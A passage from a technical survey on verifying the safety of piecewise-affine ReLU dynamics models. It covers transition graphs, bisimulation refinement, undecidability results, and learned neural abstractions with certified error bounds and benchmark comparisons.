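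Vincent and Schwager use the same idea backwards to find the states that lead into a given set. The preimage of a connected set may be disconnected, so they first check that the model is invertible with a continuous inverse, a check the forward search doesn't need. For the ten-step van der Pol model, this approach reduced the search from 33,946 regions to 2,735.

These savings depend on the graph having few edges. Pola and Di Benedetto report edge counts for a system with two state variables, two inputs and four affine regions, which they split into finer and finer cells:

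| Cells | Edges | Edges per cell | Share of possible pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 | 2.1 | 15% | 0.4 s |
| 48 | 166 | 3.5 | 7% | 2.4 s |
| 172 | 814 | 4.7 | 3% | 29 s |
| 564 | 4,847 | 8.6 | 1.5% | 408 s |

The number of edges per cell rises, but the share of possible pairs that are joined by an edge falls. If the taxiing model had nine edges per region, the forward search would need about 3.4 million linear programs, which would take about an hour at a millisecond each. A model that stretches its regions strongly would need many more linear programs, because the image of each region would cover many regions.

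### When correct edges rule out nothing

The tent map sends each of its two regions onto the whole interval [0, 1], so the exact graph has all four possible edges. Every path in the graph matches a real trajectory, because the T-step map has 2^T regions, one for each length-T sequence of the original two. But the graph can't be used to rule anything out, since either region can be reached from the other in one step.

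For example, the trajectory from 0.2 ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.8, so it never enters [0.9, 1]. In the graph, 0.2 lies in the left node and [0.9, 1] in the right node, and an edge leads from left to right. A wider start set causes similar trouble over short times. States in [0, 0.1] need at least four steps to reach [0.9, 1], whereas the graph allows the move in one. (In the long run the graph is right about such start sets, because the tent map stretches any interval of states until it covers all of [0, 1].)

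A contracting map with the same number of regions behaves very differently. Let g(x) = 0.5x for x ≥ 0 and 0.25x for x < 0, on the domain [−1, 1]. The ReLU network ¼ReLU(x + 1) + ¼ReLU(x) − ¼ computes this map. It maps [0, 1] to [0, 0.5] and [−1, 0] to [−0.25, 0], so each region maps into itself. The transition graph therefore has two nodes, each with an edge only to itself, which proves that no trajectory from a negative state ever becomes positive.

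However, the linear program for closed regions doesn't produce this graph. Both regions contain 0, and g(0) = 0, so x = 0 is a feasible solution in both directions and adds an edge each way between the nodes. These edges don't affect soundness, but they make the proof fail. Yordanov and Belta avoid such edges by ignoring cell boundaries because they have no volume. That is unsafe for ReLU models like F, which send a whole half-plane onto a boundary.

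A safe remedy is to assign each boundary state to exactly one region, the one just beyond it in a fixed direction v that isn't parallel to any face. For states on the outer edge of the domain, the list of regions must extend slightly beyond the domain. An inequality a·x ≤ b then becomes strict if a·v > 0 and stays as it is otherwise. One can test a mixture of strict and ordinary inequalities by adding an unknown t ≤ 1, replacing each strict a·x < b with a·x + t ≤ b, and maximizing t. There is an edge exactly when the maximum is positive. For g, with v pointing left, the cells are [−1, 0] and (0, 1], and the two unwanted edges disappear, so the partition is a bisimulation.

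Two cells were enough for g only because the question was about signs. Suppose the start set is [0.2, 0.4] and the bad set is [0.6, 1]. The model is safe because every step halves a positive state, but both sets overlap the same cell, so the proof fails before the first step. The map f(x) = 0.5x has a single region on [−1, 1], so its one-node graph can't separate any start set from any bad set.

Region boundaries lie where the model's slope changes, but a safety proof requires boundaries that separate the trajectories that stay safe from those that don't. These boundaries coincide for g and the question about signs, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will. When they don't, the proof requires splitting the regions further, which keeps the dynamics exact but adds nodes.

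### Models with inputs

Many learned models also take a control input u, such as a motor's torque, so the next state is f(x, u). *Symbolic Reachability Analysis of High Dimensional Max-Plus Linear Systems* (2020) follows the usual definition of a PWA system with inputs, in which polyhedra divide the joint space of states and inputs. A ReLU network divides this space in the same way. With n state variables and m inputs, its regions have n + m dimensions, and f(x, u) = Cx + Bu + d on each region. Vincent and Schwager's pendulum model has 217 regions in the three-dimensional space of angle, angular speed and torque.

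Projecting these regions onto the states doesn't give a partition, because the projections overlap. For example, a model with state x and input u, both between −1 and 1, might have the single neuron ReLU(x + u). The neuron is on in one region and off in the other. For every x strictly between −1 and 1, some inputs turn it on and others turn it off, so both regions project onto the whole interval. The state alone therefore doesn't determine which affine map applies.

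One solution is to keep the joint regions as nodes. There is an edge from Pᵢ to Pⱼ if some state x, input u and next input u′ satisfy

(x, u) in Pᵢ and (Cᵢx + Bᵢu + dᵢ, u′) in Pⱼ.

This is one linear program with n + 2m unknowns and needs no projection. For the pendulum, the program has four unknowns, and there are 47,089 pairs of regions. If the resulting graph has no path from a start region to a bad region, the model is safe whatever the inputs are.

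Pola and Di Benedetto use cells in the state space instead. This is simpler for their systems than for most ReLU models, because the state alone determines which affine map applies. They draw an edge from one cell to another if some input takes some state in the first cell to the second. When they split a cell according to where its states can go, the pieces may overlap, because one state can reach different cells under different inputs.

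Choosing inputs that keep a system safe is harder, because every state in a cell needs an input that works. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) studies linear systems where the cell and the target are the same polytope. Deciding whether every state has an input that keeps the system inside is coNP-complete when the polytope is given by inequalities, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the polytope is instead given by its corners, the problem is easy, because the states that have a suitable input form a convex set, so if every corner has one, every state does. This makes the check practical for two or three state variables, where cells usually have few corners.

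A stricter test doesn't use the corners and requires one input that works for the whole cell. For each inequality a·y ≤ β of the target, a linear program maximizes a·Cx over the states x of the cell. One more linear program then searches for a single u that satisfies all the inequalities when a·Cx is replaced by its maximum in each. The test can fail even when every state has its own suitable input.

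If a ReLU controller computes u from x, none of this is necessary, because the regions of the combined network lie in the state space and do not overlap.

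## Refining the regions, and when refinement never ends

When the activation regions are too coarse for a safety proof, a verifier can split them further without losing the exact dynamics. It can cut along the start and bad sets, a grid, or the preimages of other cells. Cutting along preimages can eventually make the graph a bisimulation, but for some models the process never ends. No algorithm can answer every safety question about ReLU models.

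### Cutting along the start set and the bad set

For g, the map from the previous section that halves positive states, the two regions could not separate the start set [0.2, 0.4] from the bad set [0.6, 1]. Cutting the region (0, 1] at 0.6 gives the cells [−1, 0], (0, 0.6) and [0.6, 1]. The image of the middle cell is (0, 0.3), so its only edge leads back to itself, and the proof succeeds.

With more state variables, suppose the bad set is a polyhedron S with m inequalities. The part of a region inside S is convex. The part outside may not be, but it splits into at most m convex pieces, where piece i contains the states that satisfy the first i − 1 inequalities and violate the ith. A box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities, so a region that overlaps it becomes at most 2n + 1 cells. Regions entirely inside or outside S stay whole. *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*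 (Yordanov and Belta, 2010) handles arbitrary linear inequalities this way and notes that some of the cells have identical dynamics. If the bad set is curved, replacing it with a polyhedron that contains it keeps the proof sound.

### Adding a grid

These cuts can leave very large cells elsewhere, and Pola and Di Benedetto's bound on the distance between the graph and the system depends on the largest cell. Intersecting every region with every box of a grid makes all cells small. Each intersection is a convex polyhedron defined by the region's inequalities and the box's 2n inequalities.

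There are far fewer cells than region–box pairs. A model with two state variables and one layer of 40 neurons has at most 821 regions. A k × k grid adds k² − 1 cells, plus one for every point where a grid line crosses a neuron's line. The grid has 2(k − 1) lines inside the domain, so there are at most 80(k − 1) such points. A 10 × 10 grid therefore gives at most 1,640 cells, compared with 82,100 pairs. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid gives at most 1,080,740 cells, only 8% more than the number of boxes, because most boxes now lie within a single region. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the grid splits regions even where the proof doesn't require it.

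### Cutting by preimages

The preimage of a cell Q is the set of all states that move into Q. The part of the preimage in a cell P is exactly the set of states that satisfy the constraints of the edge test from P to Q, so this part is a convex polyhedron. A program can write down its inequalities directly, without eliminating variables as it may have to when computing an image.

Preimages lead to an algorithm that tries to turn any starting partition into a bisimulation:

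1. Cut the regions along the start set and the bad set, and assign every boundary state to one cell.
2. Compute the edges of the graph.
3. Choose a cell P that has edges to several cells Q₁, …, Qₖ. If there is no such cell, stop.
4. Replace P with k pieces, where piece j contains the states of P that move into Qⱼ.
5. Recompute the edges into and out of the new pieces, and return to step 3.

Each state has only one successor, so the pieces in step 4 don't overlap, and together they make up P. Splitting P can create more work, because a cell that had a single edge to P may have edges to several pieces of P. If P had an edge to itself, the program must also test every pair of its pieces.

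When the algorithm stops, each cell has exactly one outgoing edge, provided that trajectories stay in the domain or an extra node represents everything outside it. A start cell is safe if the path along these edges returns to a cell it has already visited without reaching a bad cell, because from then on it only repeats the same cells.

Yordanov and Belta point out that splitting a cell with k successors gives at most k pieces if the system is deterministic, but up to 2^k if it is nondeterministic. Adding a disturbance to cover a model's error makes the model nondeterministic, so a cell with nine successors could split into as many as 512 pieces instead of at most nine.

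### The algorithm on g and on the tent map

For g with the bad set x ≥ 0.6, the algorithm starts with the three cells [−1, 0], (0, 0.6) and [0.6, 1]. Each of the first two maps into itself, and the third maps onto [0.3, 0.5], which lies in the middle cell. Every cell has one outgoing edge, so the algorithm stops without making another cut.

The algorithm needs more cells when trajectories take longer to leave the bad set. If the bad set is x ≥ 0.2, states from 0.4 upwards are still in it after one step, so the algorithm cuts at 0.4. It then cuts at 0.8 for the same reason and stops with five cells. For a bad set x ≥ c, it cuts at c, 2c, 4c and so on up to 1, so even c = 0.001 needs only 12 cells.

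For the tent map, the algorithm starts with the cells [0, 1/2] and (1/2, 1]. Each has edges to both, so the algorithm cuts them at 1/4 and 3/4. Each quarter then maps onto a half, which now consists of two cells, so the next cuts produce eighths. If each round splits every cell once, k rounds produce 2^(k+1) intervals of equal width. Every interval still maps onto two intervals, so the algorithm never stops.

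No other way of cutting would help. Two states in the same cell of a bisimulation must pass through the same sequence of regions forever. But the tent map doubles the distance between two states whenever they are in the same region, so two different states must eventually land in different regions. Every cell of a bisimulation would therefore contain only one state.

For any model, if the starting cells are just its activation regions, the cells after k rounds are the activation regions of the model applied k + 1 times. Nine rounds would turn the van der Pol model's 248 regions into 33,946 cells. The algorithm stops only if the number of cells stops growing.

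If refinement starts with property cuts, stopping after k rounds still gives exact answers for the next k steps. The states in each cell are either all in the bad set or all outside it, both now and at each of those steps. Any path that reaches a bad cell within k steps therefore corresponds to real trajectories, but longer paths can be spurious.

### Refining only undecided cells

A safety proof doesn't need a full bisimulation. For example, a tent map with slope 1.6 instead of 2 never exceeds 0.8. If the bad set is [0.9, 1], no edge leads into the bad cell, so the three cells [0, 1/2], (1/2, 0.9) and [0.9, 1] prove that every trajectory that starts below 0.9 is safe. This map still has no finite bisimulation that respects its regions, because it stretches distances within each one.

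Yordanov and Belta use this freedom in a method for PWA systems. They state the property in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter this set" or "visit this set again and again", and search for the largest set of initial states from which all trajectories satisfy it. For a safety property, the method marks a cell as safe if no path from it reaches a bad cell, and as unsafe if every path does. Their program splits only the remaining cells, and only while they are large enough, so it always terminates.

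They applied the method to models of two synthetic gene networks. For a two-gene switch, they computed which initial states lead to each equilibrium, and for a three-gene network, they computed initial states that guarantee oscillation.

Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2013) show in *Formal analysis of piecewise affine systems through formula-guided refinement* that the graph identifies every satisfying initial state if and only if no cell contains both a state that satisfies the property and one that doesn't. A bisimulation always meets this condition, but a much coarser partition may meet it too. Their algorithm replaces all settled parts of the search with a few dummy nodes, which keeps the search small as the number of cells grows. They can't guarantee that it terminates. If a limit on cell size or on the number of rounds stops it early, the states it has found to satisfy the property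 do satisfy it, but it may have missed others.

On the original tent map with the bad set [0.9, 1], this refinement would run forever. Cutting backwards from the bad set for three steps shows that 40% of [0, 1] is unsafe, and further steps increase this share. But some states, such as 0.2, are safe, and every interval around a safe state contains unsafe states, because the map stretches the interval until it covers [0, 1]. Some cells therefore always remain undecided.

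Simulation settles the case of 0.2, whose trajectory soon alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. Simulation also works for any other fraction, because the tent map sends a fraction with denominator q to another fraction with denominator q, so the trajectory must eventually repeat. The points 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 could serve as cells in a finite proof, but preimage cuts would never isolate them.

The CPS-VO web page *FaPAS/FFaPAS* describes the two tools that implement these methods as provably correct but computationally demanding and generally conservative. *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, by Yordanov, Tumova and colleagues, partitions the inputs as well as the states and constructs controllers that satisfy a formula.

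Yordanov and colleagues assume that the matrix of every affine map is invertible, which fails in ReLU models for regions where a whole layer is off. Yordanov and Belta ignore cell boundaries and acknowledge that this can matter if trajectories stay on a boundary forever or enter one from inside a cell. A version for ReLU models must therefore assign every boundary state to a cell, as in step 1 above.

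### Contracting models have finite bisimulations

The algorithm stopped for g because g's trajectories shrink towards zero. Ding and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for stable linear models x′ = Ax. They use a polyhedral Lyapunov function V(x), defined as the largest absolute value among the entries of Lx for a suitable matrix L. Each step multiplies V by at most some ρ < 1, so V(Ax) ≤ ρV(x). For every r > 0, the states with V(x) ≤ r form a polytope.

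They study the states between an outer polytope X and an inner polytope D. Both polytopes come from V and contain the equilibrium at the origin. D is a single cell, because no trajectory leaves it and the property doesn't depend on where in D the state is. They divide the rest of X into nested slices so that V on the outer edge of each slice is at most 1/ρ times its value on the inner edge. Every step therefore moves a state at least one slice inwards.

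The algorithm can therefore work from the inside out. It cuts the first slice by the preimage of D, the second by the preimages of all cells further in, and so on. Later cuts never affect a finished slice, because no trajectory moves outwards. There are finitely many slices, so the algorithm stops. In their two-dimensional example, ρ is 0.94 and X is about twice as wide as D, which gives 11 slices. The bisimulation has 320 cells, and a 2011 laptop computed it in three minutes.

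*Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues, 2012) extends the theorem to systems that can apply any of several matrices at each step, as long as one function V decreases under all of them. Its example adds a second matrix to the one that Ding and colleagues used and keeps the same X, D and ρ, and the number of cells rises to 9,677.

Refinement may never end unless D is excluded. For example, suppose a model shrinks the plane by 10% and rotates it by one radian at each step, and the bad set is a half-plane whose edge passes through the origin. Each successive preimage rotates the half-plane back by another radian, and its edge never returns to an earlier position because π is irrational. The algorithm would therefore never stop, even though every trajectory converges to the origin. If D is excluded, the algorithm stops because a trajectory can spend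 only a limited number of steps outside D.

Neither theorem covers ReLU models, but the argument applies to them if the starting partition includes the activation regions. If V(f(x)) ≤ ρV(x) throughout X, each step still moves inwards, and preimages are still finite unions of polyhedra. The condition on V can be checked region by region. V is affine on the part of a region where one entry of Lx has the largest absolute value, so a few linear programs decide whether the inequality holds there. A model that fails this test for one choice of V may pass it for another.

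### Why no algorithm works for every model

A model without a finite bisimulation may still have an easy safety question, as the tent map does for the start state 0.2. But reachability for PWA maps with two state variables is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every case correctly in finite time. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) credits this result to a 1994 paper by Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon.

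The proof turns a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any computer program, into a PWA map. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) gives an encoding of this kind. The digits of one coordinate store the tape to the left of the machine's head. The digits of the other store the machine's internal state, the symbol under the head and the tape to the right. Moving the head shifts a digit from one coordinate to the other, which takes only multiplication, division and the addition of constants. The leading digits determine the machine's next action, and points that share them lie in one small rectangle, so each rectangle needs only one affine map. If an algorithm could decide whether the map ever reaches the states that represent a halted machine, it could decide whether any program halts, which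 is impossible.

Such a map must be continuous for a ReLU network to compute it, but neighbouring rectangles with different affine maps would normally cause jumps. Bazille and colleagues choose digits that leave gaps between the rectangles, and fill the gaps so that the whole map is continuous. They state the undecidability result for continuous maps on a bounded domain. Every continuous PWA function can be written as a ReLU network, so the result applies to ReLU models with only two state variables.

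*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) builds such a network. It simulates a two-counter machine, a program that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers but can still carry out any computation. The three state variables hold the current line number and the two counters. For each line of the program, a small subnetwork checks whether the line number matches and, if so, executes the instruction. The network has six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and reachability is undecidable even from a single start state. The result is about controllers, but the controlled system only copies the network's output into the state, so the network itself is the dynamics model. The construction needs an unbounded state space because the counters can grow without limit.

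Stability can also be undecidable. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, explains that the earlier undecidability proof for two state variables allows maps with jumps, while a proof for continuous maps uses three. Löfberg then considers model-predictive control (MPC), in which the controller optimizes the predicted future at every step, and proves that it is undecidable whether all trajectories of such a system converge to the equilibrium, even if the controller looks only one step ahead.

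The simplest version of the proof uses the system x′ = 2Ax + u, where the controller chooses u to minimize ‖u‖² + ‖x′‖² while keeping every entry of x′ between −1 and 1. Substituting u = x′ − 2Ax turns the objective into 2‖x′ − Ax‖² plus a term that doesn't depend on the choice. The best x′ is therefore the allowed point closest to Ax, which is Ax with each entry clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Earlier work had shown that stability is undecidable for these clipped linear systems. They are also simple ReLU networks, because ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1 clips a number v to the same range. Stability is therefore undecidable even for networks with one hidden layer and two neurons per state variable, if the number of state variables can vary.

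Even maps with one state variable and two affine pieces are hard to analyse. Kurganskyy and Potapov (2015), in *Reachability problems for PAMs*, say it is an open problem whether an algorithm can always decide if one point reaches another under such a map. They solve a class of cases by tracking the prime factors of denominators, as in the tent-map argument above. For maps in this class, the power of each prime in the denominator either stays bounded or never falls once it is large enough.

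Ghahremani and colleagues later proved that the problem is decidable for two-piece maps that are one-to-one, but described the general case as still open. Both papers allow maps with jumps. A continuous one-to-one map in one dimension is always increasing or always decreasing, so its trajectories are simple, and the difficult cases that Ghahremani and colleagues solved can't arise in a ReLU model.

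### Limited time and limited precision

Safety becomes decidable if the question covers only T steps. Bazille and colleagues prove that deciding whether some start state reaches a target set within T steps is NP-complete for continuous PWA maps with two or more state variables. (This measures complexity relative to T itself, not its number of digits.) The problem is in NP because, given a guessed sequence of regions, one linear program can check whether any start state follows it to the target.

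The proof that the problem is also NP-hard encodes the question of whether some whole numbers in a given list add up to B. The digits of one coordinate record which numbers to include, and the other coordinate keeps the running total. The start set contains every possible choice, so a trajectory reaches the target exactly when some choice adds up to B.

Proving safety for T steps requires ruling out all sequences of regions, which makes the problem coNP-complete. In practice, the difficulty depends on how many sequences actually occur, since checking each one takes only one linear program.

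Bazille and colleagues also study maps that round every coordinate down to a multiple of 2^−n after each step. Such a map has finitely many states on a bounded domain, so reachability over any number of steps is decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. A model running on a computer also has finitely many states, so undecidability applies only to its idealized version with exact arithmetic. Having finitely many states is little help in practice, since a pair of 32-bit numbers can take 2^64 values, about 18 billion billion.

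### Safe, unsafe or unknown

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that always terminates with the correct answer, but a verifier can still be correct whenever it reaches a verdict and report "unknown" when it runs out of time.

Such a verifier can run two searches at once. The first looks for a counterexample by checking longer and longer sequences of regions from the start set to the bad set. If the model is unsafe, this search eventually finds a start state that proves it. Schilling and Zimmermann show that the same holds when a ReLU network controls a system from a fairly broad class, including systems that switch between linear maps. The second search refines the cells until the graph has no path from a start cell to a bad cell, which proves that the model is safe.

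For some safe models, neither search can succeed, because no partition into finitely many polyhedral cells with rational coefficients proves safety, whether the cells come from activation regions, a grid or anything else. If every safe model had such a proof, a program could list these partitions one by one and test each with linear programs while the first search looked for a counterexample. One of the two would always succeed, so safety would be decidable, but it is undecidable.

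An "unknown" result can still be useful. By the time the verifier stops, the first search has proved the model safe for some number of steps, and the second may have proved part of the start set safe forever.

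## Training models that have few regions

Whoever trains a network can influence how many regions it has, while a verifier has to work with the regions of the finished network. One can train a very small network, allow only a few ReLUs in a larger one, or merge regions whose affine maps are similar. All of these usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so a safety proof for the real system has to assume a larger disturbance to cover the added error.

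### How accurate a model with few regions can be

The network's regions and their affine maps Cx + d describe the network f exactly, however inaccurate f is as a model of the real dynamics r. If r(x) and f(x) differ by at most ε throughout the domain, the real successor of x is Cx + d + w, where w is an unknown error of length at most ε, as in the edge test.

The number of regions limits how small ε can be. For example, the logistic map 4x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is a parabola with second derivative c = −8. The best affine fit to a parabola over an interval of width h has a maximum error of |c|h²/16, which is h²/2 for this map. If a model has k affine pieces, at least one has width 1/k or more, so the model's maximum error is at least 1/(2k²). Pieces of equal width achieve this bound. Ten regions therefore give ε = 0.005 at best, and reducing ε a hundredfold takes ten times as many regions.

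For dynamics that curve in every direction, the required number of regions grows like ε^(−n/2). With six state variables, making ε a hundred times smaller requires a million times as many regions. Good training can place the regions well, but it can't slow this growth.

Small errors also accumulate. If f stretches distances by a factor of at most s, then after T steps a real trajectory can be as far as ε(1 + s + ⋯ + s^(T−1)) from the model's trajectory. For the tent map, s = 2, so with ε = 0.001 the bound after ten steps is 1.023, which is more than the width of the domain.

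### Learning a small network and proving its error

Abate and colleagues start with known equations, in which r(x) is the state's rate of change, and train a small ReLU network f to replace them. Two programs, a learner and a certifier, take turns:

1. The learner samples states from the domain and trains the network by gradient descent to reproduce r at those states.
2. The learner sets a candidate bound ε, which is either a target chosen in advance or a value slightly above the largest error in the sample.
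3. The certifier searches the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds ε. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic has a solution.
4. If the certifier finds such a state, the learner adds it and some nearby states to the sample and trains again. If the certifier proves that no such state exists, the loop ends.

To prove soundness, take any trajectory x(t) of the real system that stays in the domain, and let w(t) = r(x(t)) − f(x(t)). The trajectory's rate of change is r(x(t)) = f(x(t)) + w(t), and the certifier has proved that w(t) is never longer than ε. The trajectory is therefore also a trajectory of the network with a disturbance of up to ε. If no trajectory of the disturbed network reaches the bad set, no real trajectory does. When the real system has its own disturbance of size up to δ, the certifier must prove that the network's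 error is at most ε − δ, so that the two total at most ε.

This argument doesn't require r to have a Lipschitz constant, so it covers equations that contain √x, whose slope is infinite at x = 0.

### Regions as modes of a hybrid automaton

The disturbed network is a hybrid automaton with one mode for each activation region. In each mode, the state's rate of change is Cx + d + w. Abate and colleagues list the modes with a tree search over the neurons.

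The edges are simpler than in discrete time, because a continuous trajectory can only pass between regions that touch. An exact test would check whether the flow points outwards anywhere on a shared face. Abate and colleagues use a faster rule that connects any two regions with a common corner, which may add unnecessary edges but never misses a real one.

SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid automata with affine dynamics, then analyses the automaton. Unlike the graph analyses in the earlier sections, it tracks the set of reachable states inside each mode instead of treating a whole cell as one state, but its results cover only a fixed length of time, between 1 and 2 time units in the six benchmarks below. Abate and colleagues compare it with Flow*, an established tool that encloses the trajectories of the original equations using Taylor polynomials.

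| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 14 + 14 | 12 | 308 s | failed after 1,034 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12 + 10 | 32 | 59 s | no result |

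The neural abstraction proved safety in all six cases. Flow* was 165 times faster on the jet engine and about 3.5 times faster on the steam governor. On the exponential benchmark, which nests an exponential inside a sine, Flow*'s error bounds blew up before the end of the time span. Flow* could not handle the other three benchmarks because it needs derivatives, and they contain roots with infinite slope at zero.

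Most of the time goes into building the abstraction. For the jet engine, the certifier took 194 of the 215 seconds and SpaceEx took 1.8. SpaceEx took at most 5.5 seconds on any benchmark. Since the network and ε don't depend on the start set or the bad set, answering a second safety question about the same system would take only the few seconds of running SpaceEx again.

The networks have few regions mainly because they are small and the functions they learn are simple. The training loss has no term that rewards a low region count. The jet engine's network has 26 hidden neurons and eight regions, whereas the N²/2 rule for random weights predicts 338.

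Abate and colleagues say that larger problems are difficult because SMT solving becomes very slow for complicated formulas with many variables, and SpaceEx performs poorly with many modes. None of the six benchmarks has more than three state variables.

### Learned regions compared with a mesh

A traditional alternative divides the state space into equal simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and interpolates the dynamics between their corners. For the jet engine, Abate and colleagues give an error bound of 1.33 for a mesh of 8 triangles, while networks with 9 regions on average reach 0.11. With 128 triangles the bound is 0.083, and networks with 61 regions reach 0.058.

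This comparison somewhat favours the networks. The mesh's error bound comes from a general formula based on second derivatives and triangle size, whereas a solver checks the network's actual error, so a solver might certify a smaller error for the same mesh. The averages also exclude failed runs, including half of the runs for the smallest network on the exponential benchmark.

The mesh's error falls faster than the networks' as the number of pieces grows. Doubling the number of triangles halves the mesh's error bound, as the ε^(−n/2) rule predicts for two state variables, whereas the networks needed almost seven times as many regions to halve their error. If both trends continued, the mesh would overtake the networks at roughly 300 pieces. Abate and colleagues accept that very fine meshes are more accurate, but SpaceEx couldn't handle that many modes. Learned regions therefore have an advantage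 when the verifier can handle only a few dozen cells.

### Constant, affine or smooth pieces

In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) compare three kinds of network to see whether affine pieces are the right choice. The rate of change on each region is constant if the last hidden layer uses a step function and affine if it uses ReLUs. A network with sigmoids, which are smooth, doesn't divide the state space, so the abstraction has a single nonlinear mode.

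The same certifier works for all three, so all three are sound. Edwards and colleagues train the networks with constant pieces differently, because a step function has zero gradient almost everywhere. They use particle swarm optimization, which moves a population of candidate networks through the space of weights without gradients.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Each entry shows the error bound (summed over the state variables), the number of modes, and the time to compute the states reachable within one time unit. A neural ODE is a network that gives a rate of change.

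| Benchmark | State variables | Constant | Affine | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.22; 5.3 modes; 0.01 s | 0.09; 7 modes; 0.08 s | 0.07; 1 mode; 4.4 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 1.21; 26.5 modes; 0.7 s | 0.12; 14 modes; 1.0 s | 0.08; 1 mode; 69 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 1.97; 73.4 modes; 16 s | 0.12; 23.8 modes; 4.4 s | 0.08; 1 mode; 266 s |
| Neural ODE | 2 | 1.83; 63.1 modes; 1.6 s | 0.20; 5.8 modes; 0.04 s | 0.20; 1 mode; 77 s |
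| Larger water tank | 4 | 2.57; 1.5 modes; 16 s | 0.80; 8.1 modes; 0.1 s | 0.35; 1 mode; 30 s |
| Largest water tank | 6 | not tried | 1.30; 16 modes; 0.3 s | not tried |

Edwards and colleagues conclude that constant pieces generally make the reachability computation fastest in low dimensions. Their averages support this only for the first two rows. In the other rows, affine pieces are more accurate and faster to analyse, because a large disturbance makes the reachable set spread into more modes. Smooth networks are usually the most accurate but take far longer to analyse.

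The six-variable model has only one nonlinear term, the square root of one variable, and is otherwise affine, so the result is a smaller step up from three variables than it sounds. Dynamics that curve in all six directions would need many more regions for the same accuracy. Even with only one nonlinear term, building and analysing the abstraction took seven minutes on average, and three attempts reached the half-hour limit.

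Edwards and colleagues also tighten ε after training. A single ε has to cover the worst error in the domain, though the network may be much more accurate in other regions. They therefore use the solver to try to certify a smaller εᵢ for each region. If the solver refutes the smaller bound for some region, the global ε still holds there, so the abstraction stays sound.

The neural ODE benchmark is the closest to the problem of a learned model with too many regions. Its network has three hidden layers of smooth tanh neurons. A ReLU network with five hidden neurons replaces it, with a certified error, and the whole process takes 18 seconds. Flow* takes 205 seconds on the original network. The abstraction is sound for the original network, which itself only approximates the real system. If the original network is within ε₁ of the real system and the small one is within ε₂ of the original, a proof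 about the real system that uses the small network must allow for a disturbance of ε₁ + ε₂.

### When there are no equations to check

The certifier needs a formula for r, but many dynamics models come from recordings of a system whose equations nobody knows. In *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2023) use such recordings to train a small network in each box of a divided state space, then measure the mean squared error. Their reachable sets enclose every state the model can reach, but may not enclose every state the real system can reach, because an average error over test data doesn't limit the error at any particular state.

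A bound from recordings requires an assumption about the system between the recorded states. Suppose that r stretches distances by at most L and f by at most s, that every state in the domain lies within ρ of a recorded one, and that the network's error at the recorded states is at most e. Going from any state to the nearest recorded one and back then gives

ε = e + (L + s)ρ.

The first term is easy to measure, but L is usually a guess. The number of recordings needed to make ρ small also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

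### Networks with only a few ReLUs

A network can have many state variables and still have few regions if most of its units are linear. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, introduce a recurrent network of this kind. Its state z consists of M numbers, and its next state is

z′ = Az + Wφ(z) + h,

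where φ applies a ReLU to the last P entries of z and leaves the others unchanged. The first few entries of z are the measured quantities, and the rest are hidden variables that serve as memory.

The signs of the last P entries of z determine the activation pattern, so there are at most 2^P regions, whatever M is. Each boundary is a hyperplane on which one of those entries is zero. The regions are therefore known before training and don't have to be enumerated.

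A few ReLUs can be enough to produce complicated behaviour. Brenner and colleagues trained these networks on data from the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos, and recovered the simplest piecewise affine descriptions already known. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) finds that networks with few nonlinear units often match or beat fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or the task involves switching between linear regimes.

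Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, derive a lower limit on the number of regions from the system's fixed points, the states that don't change from one step to the next. In a region with the affine map Cx + d, a fixed point satisfies x = Cx + d. If I − C is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution, which may lie outside the region, so the region contains at most one fixed point. A model that reproduces Q fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions. For instance, the tent map has fixed points at 0 and 2/3, so a model needs at least two regions to reproduce both. The argument applies to any ReLU dynamics model.

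Training a network of the minimum size directly often fails. Tamura and Tanaka start with ten ReLUs and then shrink the network:

1. They run the trained network and record which regions its trajectory visits and how it moves between them.
2. They compute which of these regions contain a fixed point.
3. They look for ReLUs to replace with linear units. Each replacement merges the regions that differ only in that unit, and they reject any replacement that would merge two regions with different fixed points.
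4. They retrain the smaller network from the old weights, with the original network as its teacher. Over 200 passes through the data, the chosen ReLUs gradually become linear.

They tested the method on Chua circuits, which are chaotic systems whose trajectories wind around several "scrolls", and on a four-wing system by Dadras. They used 30 random starts for each. Success means reaching the smallest possible number of visited regions, and the last column gives the share of fixed points that the retrained models place correctly.

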